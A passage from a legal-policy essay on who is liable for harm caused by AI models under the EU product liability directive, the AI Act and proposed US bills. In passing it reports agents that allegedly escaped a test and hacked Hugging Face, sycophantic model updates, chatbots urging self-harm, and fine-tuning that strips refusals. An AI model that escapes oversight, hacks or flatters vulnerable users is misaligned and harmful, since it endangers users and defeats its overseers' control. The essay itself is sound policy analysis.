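Under the directive, a manufacturer has control when it adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or when it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control as long as it can supply software updates, even if it never does. A developer clearly has control of a model it hosts. It also has control of a version that a customer fine-tunes through the developer's service, because the developer runs the training.

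Open weights are harder to classify. OpenAI can't change a copy of gpt-oss on somebody's laptop, but it can publish a corrected version for the owner to download. On a literal reading of the rule, that counts as being able to supply an update. The recitals add that a manufacturer isn't liable for a missing security update if supplying or installing it is beyond its control, for example because the owner didn't install one that was available. A court might therefore expect OpenAI to publish a fix for a serious flaw, but not hold it liable when owners don't install the fix.

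OpenAI's licence for gpt-oss creates another difficulty because it permits anyone to modify the model. If a general licence counted as consent, every altered version would be within OpenAI's control, including versions that other people had deliberately made dangerous. Courts will probably want more specific consent. According to the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. But an express licence actively gives permission, so developers can't be sure that courts will take this view.

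### Who can be liable

An app company that sells a companion chatbot is the manufacturer of the app, even if another company trained the model. It is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work. The model's developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the app defective. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can then divide it between themselves. They can't use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person.

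The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or from the app company's instructions. The American component rule similarly protects the supplier of a sound part, but the directive has no separate liability for helping to integrate a sound part. Under these rules, Google would not have been liable as a component manufacturer for supplying Character Technologies with sound chips.

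Kumma's owners could choose between models on a web page, which raises the question of whose component each model was. In a similar example in the recitals, a television's maker is liable for defects in a video app that it presents as included, even though the buyer has to download the app from another company. FoloToy would probably be liable for every model on its menu, but not for one that a parent had installed without its involvement.

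FoloToy is in Singapore, so a family in France might struggle to collect from it. The directive also makes the European importer liable, as well as any representative the manufacturer has appointed in the EU. If there is neither, the family can claim against a company that stored and dispatched the toy. A shop becomes liable if it fails to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

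These substitutes work best for physical goods, since software sold directly from a foreign server may have no importer, warehouse or shop. The AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. A claimant could try suing that representative, but it is uncertain whether someone appointed to deal with regulators would count as one of these substitutes.

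### Modifiers

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes its manufacturer. Courts first check whether product safety law defines a substantial modification for that kind of product. If it sets no threshold, the modification has to meet two conditions:

- it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
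- it changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

Retraining a general chatbot as a romantic companion could easily meet both conditions. Removing a model's refusals clearly increases the risk, but the modifier might dispute the other condition. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so a modifier who did the same could argue that OpenAI's risk assessment had foreseen the change. If that argument succeeded, the developers who studied misuse most carefully would transfer the least responsibility to modifiers. A court could avoid this result by distinguishing changes the developer planned for from those it merely feared. A modifier who sells the modified model as its own product may also be a manufacturer in the ordinary way.

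A modifier can escape liability by proving that the damage relates to a part of the product it didn't affect. For example, a garage that replaced a car's brakes may be able to show that a steering failure caused the crash. A company that fine-tunes a model will find this much harder, because training a model on a narrow subject can change how it behaves on unrelated ones.

### Defects that appear after release

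Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. They lose this defence when the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within their control. In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively. If an update like that to a hosted chatbot led to an injury, the developer couldn't defend itself by showing that the original version was safe.

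A developer of open weights can usually rely on the defence for defects that others introduce later, but it remains liable for defects already in the weights at release, even though it can no longer fix them. This closes much of the loophole that a rule based only on retained control would leave.

The rule is less clear when a model has reasonable safeguards that other people can easily remove. A victim might argue that safeguards so easy to remove were already a defect at release. The developer could reply that foreseeable use doesn't include deliberately retraining a model to commit a crime.

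If the victim proved a defect, someone else's wrongdoing would not reduce what the developer owed. The recitals give the example of an outsider who exploits a security flaw. The victim's own carelessness can still reduce the award. American law is much less favourable to victims, because a developer could argue that the crime was a superseding cause or that a jury should assign most of the fault to the criminal.

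A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. For a hosted model, this includes knowledge that becomes available while the developer still has control, so the developer has to keep up with new research. The defence covers defects that nobody could discover, not known defects that nobody can fix. Germany's highest civil court made this distinction in 1995 in a case about an exploding mineral water bottle. By the same reasoning, a developer could not use the defence for a well-known tendency, such as flattering vulnerable users, just because there was no reliable cure.

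Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period for the modified product. Someone injured by an unaltered open model released more than ten years earlier could therefore be too late to claim.

### Free and open-source models

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who fine-tunes a model as a hobby and posts it on Hugging Face should be exempt, and a non-profit organisation normally is too. According to the recitals, the exemption is meant to avoid hampering research and innovation.

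A company can't rely on the exemption merely because it charges nothing, since commercial supply includes supply free of charge. A developer that asks for personal data in return can't rely on it either, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. OpenAI asks for neither money nor data when someone downloads gpt-oss, so it has some argument for the exemption. But OpenAI presumably hoped the release would attract developers and customers, so a court could well decide that the release was a commercial activity.

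Some open-weight models may also not qualify as free and open-source software. The recitals describe this as software that anyone can freely use, modify and redistribute, with openly shared source code. Early versions of Stable Diffusion had a licence that prohibited certain uses, and many developers publish their weights without the training data or code. Courts will have to decide how open a model must be to qualify.

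A business that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, and the software's author is not. A start-up that uses a university's free model in a paid companion app would therefore be liable for defects in the model as if it had trained the model itself. This seems fair to the university, which earned nothing from the app and had no say in it. It also gives the start-up a strong reason to test the model first. But if the start-up went bankrupt, an injured user would have nobody else to claim against unless the country had a compensation scheme, which the directive permits but doesn't require.

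### Getting the evidence

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her case plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may also have to compile new documents from information it already has. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may read a document. Character Technologies claimed that Sewell Setzer's final messages were trade secrets, but a European court could have let his mother's lawyers read them under such restrictions.

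The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A homework helper that urges a child towards suicide could be the software equivalent. The rule is close to the one Ramakrishnan proposes for American courts.

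Another presumption applies if technical complexity makes a defect or its causal link to the damage excessively difficult to prove. The claimant then needs to show only that the defect or the link is likely. Under the recitals, she doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules help much less when the model ran on somebody's own computer, because the developer has no record of those conversations to disclose. The directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The Tennessee teenagers would still have to identify the model, because a claimant needs a plausible case against a particular company before she can ask for that company's evidence.

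### The damage covered, and the abandoned second directive

Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data is used even partly for work. It excludes purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination unless they result from a kind of damage it covers.

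These rules would not let Hugging Face recover the cost of the July 2026 intrusion, or Jake Moffatt recover an airline fare. Someone in the Jane Does' position could not claim merely because an app had made sexual images of her, but she might have a claim if the images caused a psychological injury that a doctor recognised.

In September 2022, the Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases outside these limits. It would have applied to claims based on fault, and according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), it aimed to give claimants stronger procedural protection. For example, it would have made it easier for job applicants to sue if recruitment software had discriminated against them, according to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025).

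In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. Poland, which then held the Council's presidency, had wanted to keep working on it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the official notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025. People with these claims must now rely mainly on each country's existing law, and the new rules on evidence won't help them. The gap matters most for deployers such as employers, who can do harm by using an AI system badly without being its manufacturer.

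### One injury, several routes

Suppose an AI homework helper that first went on the market in 2027 encourages a 16-year-old girl in Budapest to harm herself, and she is seriously injured. Suppose also that a court accepts that the helper's behaviour was a software defect and not just bad information. Who has to compensate her depends on how the model reached her.

| What she used | Who is liable under the directive | The developer's best defence |
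|---|---|---|
| The developer's own hosted app | Developer | The defect was undiscoverable |
| Another company's app on a hosted model | App company; developer too, if the model was defective | The app's design or instructions caused the defect |
| An app fine-tuned through the developer's service | App company; probably the developer too | The customer's training data amounted to instructions |
| An app that a company fine-tuned from open weights | App company; developer too, if it released the model commercially and the defect was already there | The defect arose later, outside the developer's control |
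| An unaltered open model on her laptop | Developer, if it released the model commercially | The release was not commercial |
| An open model that a hobbyist had altered | Probably nobody, unless the original was defective and commercial | The hobbyist created the defect |

The girl is in the strongest position when she uses an app on a hosted model, because two companies may be liable and both are likely to have records. Fine-tuning through the developer's service doesn't free the developer from liability, since the developer carried out the modification. It could still argue that the app company, by choosing the training data, had effectively instructed it to make a dangerous model. That argument would be stronger if the data was plainly harmful than if it was ordinary homework answers that happened to weaken the safeguards.

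When the app company fine-tunes open weights itself, it may be the only company the girl can hold liable. To claim against the original model's developer as well, she would have to show that the model had the same defect before it was fine-tuned. Comparing the two versions might help, because anyone can still test the original weights.

If the girl runs the model on her own laptop, the result depends heavily on whether its release was commercial. If a company released one model and a university released another that was equally dangerous, two girls could suffer the same injury, but only the one who used the company's model would have a claim under the EU rule. If a hobbyist had removed the safeguards and shared the result for free, the girl could still try to sue the hobbyist for negligence under Hungarian law, but the hobbyist may be anonymous or have no money.

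### How many countries are ready

Budapest makes the example simpler because Hungary was the first country to turn the directive into national law, in December 2025. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Croatia and Lithuania had also done so. Twelve more countries had draft legislation, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest ahead. Seven, including France and Ireland, had only taken first steps, and Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some of these countries may have caught up since, but it would be surprising if all 27 met the deadline of 9 December.

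A missed deadline matters because an individual generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law includes it, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Faccini Dori* (1994). National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and someone who loses out because of the delay may be able to sue the state, but neither remedy is as good as being able to use the new rules against the manufacturer.

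The directive lets countries set stricter or more lenient rules only on some points. Finland will keep holding manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects, which could make it an attractive place to sue an AI developer. Reed Smith also notes that Finland and Sweden have drafted an easier test for when complexity helps the claimant. The directive doesn't clearly allow this, so the Court of Justice may have to decide whether they can use it.

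### The AI Act's separate duties

The AI Act regulates AI systems before anyone is hurt, and authorities enforce it with fines. It doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation, but breaking one of its safety requirements could lead a court to presume that a product was defective. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

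The act's heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. A shop that started using a general chatbot to reject job applications could therefore take on a provider's duties without changing the model's weights.

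The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, postponed these rules until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The amendment also specifies what the original provider must give the new one: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. This should help with a problem Reed and colleagues describe, that companies often don't tell their customers about risks they know of.

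The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Such a statement warns customers, but it also means that one sentence in a developer's terms can remove its duty to help. A separate rule requires companies that supply models or tools for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and assistance they will provide. Most free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. It is hard to see how a developer of open weights could negotiate such an agreement with everyone who downloads them.

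The same amendment introduced a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, that is directly relevant to the facts alleged against xAI and Stability AI. Nobody may put an AI system on the market if its purpose is to make child abuse images or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system that lacks adequate safeguards if it can foreseeably and reproducibly make such images without "significant technical modification". It might well cover a model whose safety filter anyone can switch off, but probably not one that needs extensive retraining on sexual images before it can make them.

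Whether safeguards are adequate depends partly on how much control the provider keeps. The amendment's recitals mention cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse, which any developer can do before release. They suggest that providers who retain control, for instance through a website, could also offer ways to report misuse. When people get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including whether it was open source. A developer of open weights therefore still has to take care before release, but regulators can't expect it to take measures that are no longer possible afterwards.

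### The one-third threshold for modifying a model

The AI Act has further rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A provider has to document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

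The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The main test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below this threshold. Those who exceed it have to document only their changes and the new data.

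Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a common estimate, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so this model took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. The threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, so a modifier would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

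If a business fine-tunes the same model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, it trains on 3 million tokens and uses about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold is roughly 1.7 million times higher. One modern data-centre chip, running at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second, would finish the fine-tuning in under an hour but would take about 166 years to reach the threshold. Yet a dataset of 6,000 examples was enough to make GPT-4o give hostile answers on unrelated subjects, and removing a model's refusals can take even less data.

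If a modifier doesn't know how much computing power the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The model in this example is below 10²⁵, so its substitute threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²², some 60 times lower than the real one but still far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

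Computing power has some advantages as a test, since a modifier can calculate it before starting and it roughly tracks how much new data the model will learn from. A low threshold would impose paperwork on thousands of small businesses whose changes are harmless. But computing power is a poor measure of danger. A change that uses little of it can get a model to use abilities it already had but refused to use, and a harmless change, such as teaching the model Finnish, might need much more.

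The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission states that they apply only to the AI Act. Staying below their one-third threshold for computing power therefore does not protect anyone who modifies a model from liability under the directive, which has no such threshold. If a furniture shop's fine-tuning stopped its chatbot from refusing dangerous requests, the shop would not become a model provider under the AI Act. It could still have to compensate a customer in full for a resulting injury.

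## American bills that would assign or limit liability

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's product liability directive, so injured Americans still depend mainly on state tort law. Some proposed bills would make developers liable for more of the harm their models cause, including harm caused by altered copies. Others would protect developers and leave injured people to sue whoever used the model. None of these bills has become law.

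| Proposal | What the developer would face | Who else could answer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | A duty of reasonable care that extends to most altered copies | Modifiers who use enormous computing power | Vetoed |
| AI LEAD Act (federal, 2025) | Product liability, partly without fault | Deployers who substantially modify or misuse a model, or whose developer can't pay | In committee |
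| RISE Act (federal, 2025) | Immunity for errors in professional work, in return for disclosure | The professional who used the model | In committee |
| SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) | Immunity for disasters it did not cause intentionally or recklessly | Deployers and modifiers, under existing law | Stalled |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (federal, 2026) | Civil and criminal liability for lacking reasonable safeguards against hacking | Operators who knew of the danger | Announced |

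### SB 1047 and altered copies

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent it from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". Examples included mass deaths from a biological weapon and a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

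This duty extended to altered copies. The blogger thezvi explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that a fine-tuned model still counted as a version of the original unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, in which case the modifier would have become the developer of a new model. A job like the earlier example, with 6,000 training examples, would have fallen short of that threshold by a factor of more than 20 million. The original developer's duty would therefore have remained in place if someone had stripped the refusals from an open model this way. The EU's one-third threshold is similar in size, but it determines who has to document a model rather than who has to guard against a catastrophe.

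In the bill's favour, it required only reasonable care. If a developer had tested an altered version of its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and found that the altered version stayed below a sensible danger threshold, the developer would have had a good defence no matter how others later modified the model.

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its applications. He pointed out that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that it would be strange to hold the motor's maker liable for the bomb. The comparison fits most uses of a language model, but it fits critical harms less well, because a bomb maker can easily find another motor, while a model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon might supply the hardest part. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary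 person could reasonably find elsewhere.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Critics feared that this would end open release, but the final text covered only copies the developer controlled. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu's office, describes a newer federal bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. Without a limit like SB 1047's, those developers could not comply and also publish their models' weights.

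Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, arguing that a threshold based on size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He had a point, since the bill would not have covered OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. According to OpenAI's model card, training took 2.1 million chip-hours, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations assuming a realistic chip speed. The bill gave injured people no right to sue and left enforcement mainly to the state attorney general.

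### Product liability under the AI LEAD Act

U.S. senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025. The bill would let injured people sue under federal law. It would treat every AI system as a product, so OpenAI could not defend against these federal claims by arguing that ChatGPT is a service. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises. They would also be strictly liable for a defective model that was "unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Claimants could recover for financial loss and emotional distress, which negligence law often excludes.

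Claims over a model's design would depend on its condition when the developer sold or distributed it. That wording covers weights that a developer gives away, which ordinary product liability may not cover. It fits hosted models less well, because they keep changing. Like ordinary product liability, it might not help a victim such as Hugging Face, which was harmed by an unreleased model.

A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer for intentional misuse that causes the harm, or for a "substantial modification" of the system. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, function or design and that the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated.

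This definition could leave developers of open weights liable for altered copies of their models. OpenAI's license allows changes to gpt-oss, and OpenAI anticipated that people would remove the model's refusals, so removing them might not count as a substantial modification. OpenAI could then remain liable for the altered copy if a court considered the original defective. Even if the change did count, it would protect OpenAI from strict liability only if it was the sole cause of the harm. The modifier could also be liable, because the bill's definition of a developer covers anyone who designs or produces an AI application, including an app for undressing people.

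The bill gives much more protection to a business that uses a model as its developer intended. Suppose an American airline buys a ready-made chatbot. If a customer sued the airline and the developer under the bill, the court would have to dismiss the claim against the airline as long as the developer was in the case and able to pay. The customer could still bring a state claim like Jake Moffatt's, because the bill displaces state law only where the two conflict.

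But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the airline could owe everything the developer would have owed, and its right to recover the money from the developer would be doubtful. The rule makes sense for the customer, who didn't choose the supplier. It could also push businesses away from free models made by foreign companies or small laboratories, even if those models are no more dangerous than others.

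In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Senator Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car. If the car injures a child, the parents can sue its maker. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* argues that consumers currently have no clear path to accountability. The AI LEAD Act would help, partly by making terms that waive a user's rights unenforceable.

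The best objection is to strict liability. A developer that had exercised "all possible care" would still have to pay, and the bill does not exempt volunteers or universities. The National Law Review also questions whether it is fair to apply the bill to harm that occurred before it became law. A family that had not yet sued could sue under it over a death in 2025, when no developer could have known about the new rules.

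A similar state bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, would use the developer's express warranty, instead of the intended use, to judge whether a deployer had misused a product. That test would be clearer for deployers, but it would let developers shift liability by wording their warranties carefully. The federal bill was still before the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

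### Immunity in return for disclosure

ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes liability as a stick and conditional immunity as a carrot. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed conditional immunity for developers in June 2025. Her bill, U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), would make a developer "immune from civil liability for errors" when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI to serve a client.

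In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, including hidden system prompts and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers during training. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety. It would also have to tell professionals about known limitations, and update everything within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it missed that deadline, it would lose the immunity only if the delay caused the harm.

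The immunity would cover ordinary carelessness, including errors that a reasonable developer could foresee causing harm, but not recklessness or wilful misconduct. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), published by her office, Senator Cynthia Lummis denies that this is "blanket immunity" and stresses that professionals remain responsible for their advice.

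That is reasonable if an AI tool recommends ten times the normal dose of a common drug, because a doctor should notice. But if the tool misses a tumour on a scan and no competent radiologist would have caught the error, the radiologist may not have been negligent. The developer would be immune, so the patient might not be able to recover damages from anyone. The patient probably didn't choose the tool and may never have read its model card.

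The RISE Act would not have affected the main chatbot lawsuits, because Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer used the apps themselves. Like the AI LEAD Act, it was still in committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*.

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect developers from much larger claims. A developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. It must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

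If a careless developer's agents attacked a hospital network and seriously injured patients, those patients could sue for negligence only if there were fewer than 100 of them. Weil would make developers pay extra for conduct that risks a catastrophe, whereas this bill would let a careless developer pay nothing if one happened.

The conditions also do little to make a developer use the control it retains after release. The developer must have followed its safety protocol "prior to the release of the frontier model", so a company hosting a model could arguably neglect its monitoring plan afterwards and keep the immunity. Deployers and modifiers would not get the immunity unless they had trained a frontier model of their own, so a small app company could be the only business the victims could sue.

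PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that critics consider SB 3444 unusually permissive. The best argument for the bill is that no company could pay for the worst disasters, so the threat of damages adds little deterrence, and a state might gain more from published safety plans. But OpenAI could pay for many disasters above the bill's $1 billion threshold. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited operators' liability but also arranged insurance and other money for victims, whereas SB 3444 would give victims nothing in exchange for their claims.

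The bill missed several committee deadlines, and the Illinois Senate returned it to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

### Third-party misuse and Section 230

According to The Fulcrum's summary, the White House also recommended in 2026 that Congress not hold developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools, and that it avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits. States could still enforce their own laws protecting children and consumers.

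This approach is easiest to defend when a criminal uses a general-purpose model to plan a fraud, because the criminal is far more to blame and the developer may have had no way of knowing. But a blanket rule would also protect a developer that had plenty of warning. Jane Doe 4's stepfather allegedly made thousands of abusive images of her on xAI's servers, and xAI could have stopped him. If the rule protected only developers that had taken reasonable precautions, it would add little to ordinary negligence law.

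Congress could also limit state law directly. Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ-Roll Call, describes a draft from representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Depending on its wording, such a rule might block only new statutes, or also negligence suits over how a developer trained its model.

Other legislators have tried to remove protection from AI companies. In 2023 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed ending Section 230's protection for claims involving an online service's "use or provision" of generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill when Hawley tried to pass it without a full vote. The word "provision" might have covered even Hugging Face, which does no more than store most of the models on its site.

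A March 2026 draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, would change Section 230 and impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The duty may matter more than the change to Section 230, since the *Bouck* plaintiffs overcame the Section 230 defence and still lost.

### The Senate push after the agent intrusions

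On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs held a hearing on AI agents that hack. He said, "If you break it, you pay for it" (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal hacking statute.

A US Senate bill on AI agents would make operators liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Developers would be liable if they did not put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Both could face criminal charges and civil claims.

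Hawley had described his plan as covering "reckless design", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), but the test for developers looks more like negligence. Negligence is a sensible basis for damages but a harsh one for prison, which Murphy says executives could face. OpenAI would have trouble defending itself under this test over the July attack, because it was measuring its models' hacking ability at the time. A developer of open weights would also often know that its model could hack. It could argue that training the model to refuse was a reasonable safeguard, even though other people could remove it. The announced terms don't settle whether that would be enough.

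Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law may already apply to such attacks. Criminal hacking law is less suitable because it usually requires proof of human intent. Liu reports that Ohm recommended strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, Ohm also suggested letting victims of agents' cyberattacks sue under the federal hacking statute. The second proposal would probably help Hugging Face more, because its known losses are not physical.

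Several Republicans on the subcommittee worried more about falling behind China. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, replied that the Chinese government, which tightly restricts the internet, is unlikely to let rogue agents operate unchecked. The Republicans' objection is also stronger against a pause in development than against a duty to pay for agents' break-ins, which costs a developer little if its agents commit none.

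Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the bill had been introduced, but in Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, the senators only announced it. A week after the hearing, Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

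### Why disclosure laws don't settle compensation

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, are disclosure laws for the largest developers. They require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. The Daily Herald describes Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, as mirroring both. SB 315 also requires annual outside audits but gives injured people no right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

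A state can fine a developer that breaks these laws, but the fine doesn't go to the person who was hurt. The laws also don't divide responsibility among the developer, the app company and whoever modified the model. They mainly address catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so the suicide of one teenager wouldn't qualify.

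Supporters can fairly answer that these laws are meant to reveal dangers before anyone is hurt, which lawsuits do badly. The laws may also help plaintiffs indirectly by giving them a published framework to cite, as California does against OpenAI. Some of the ChatGPT plaintiffs rely on negligence per se, which is usually available only if the broken law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred to the kind of person who was harmed. Incident reports may be harder to use, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, so a plaintiff would have to obtain them through the lawsuit.

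### Ball's case against governing by lawsuit

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, thinks tort law is the wrong way to govern frontier AI development. He objects that judges and juries would set technical standards one case at a time, after the harm, and developers could not know in advance what the law required. General-purpose models make the problem worse, because people use the same model in thousands of ways and in every state.

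Ball proposed a system of private governance instead. The government would license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers that met them. Joining would be voluntary, but a certified developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. It would lose that protection if it stopped meeting the standards, and the government could revoke the licence of an organisation that was too lax.

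This is a better bargain than SB 3444 because an expert organisation, rather than the developer, would set and check the standards. It could also revise them within months and write different ones for hosted models and open weights.

But the organisations would depend on developers for income, as credit rating agencies depended on the banks whose securities they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. The government might also hesitate to revoke the licence of an organisation that had certified most of the industry. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) makes the opposing case that liability gives companies a direct financial reason to find and fix risks before release. A certified developer would have less reason to look for dangers that the standards had missed.

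Ball's proposal also leaves a victim with no one to collect from if the customer who misused the model has no money. Courts could treat certification as strong evidence of reasonable care without making it a complete defence, or certified developers could pay into a compensation fund. His objection to juries is most persuasive for technical decisions, such as how much biology to remove from a model's training data, but much less so when a company is accused of ignoring a woman's report that one of its users is stalking her, because juries have judged that kind of carelessness for generations.

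## What the cases show when set side by side

The lawsuits and laws described so far use many different tests, from zones of risk to substantial modification, but most of the arguments depend on what a company knew about a danger and what it could have done about it at the time. Much of the information in the table below about what companies knew comes from complaints that no court has tested.

| Example | What the company knew | What it could have done, and when | What the court, law or claimant treats as decisive |
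|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face intrusion | Allegedly, that its agents had escaped before | Watched for unexpected traffic during the test | California: a foreseeable attack and misleading safety promises |
| OpenAI, *Raine* | Its systems allegedly flagged 377 messages | Changed or ended the conversations as they happened | The parents: an unsafe design, and detection without effective action |
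| Character Technologies, *Garcia* | Allegedly, the dangers of human-like characters | Checked ages, before launch or at any time afterwards | The judge: releasing the app despite known dangers |
| Google, *Garcia* | Allegedly, its own research into a similar model | Refused to help the start-up, or set conditions, before Sewell's death | The judge: substantial participation in the app, and knowledge |
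| Air Canada, *Moffatt* | Its own refund policy | Tested and corrected the chatbot at any time | The tribunal: an airline is responsible for its whole website |
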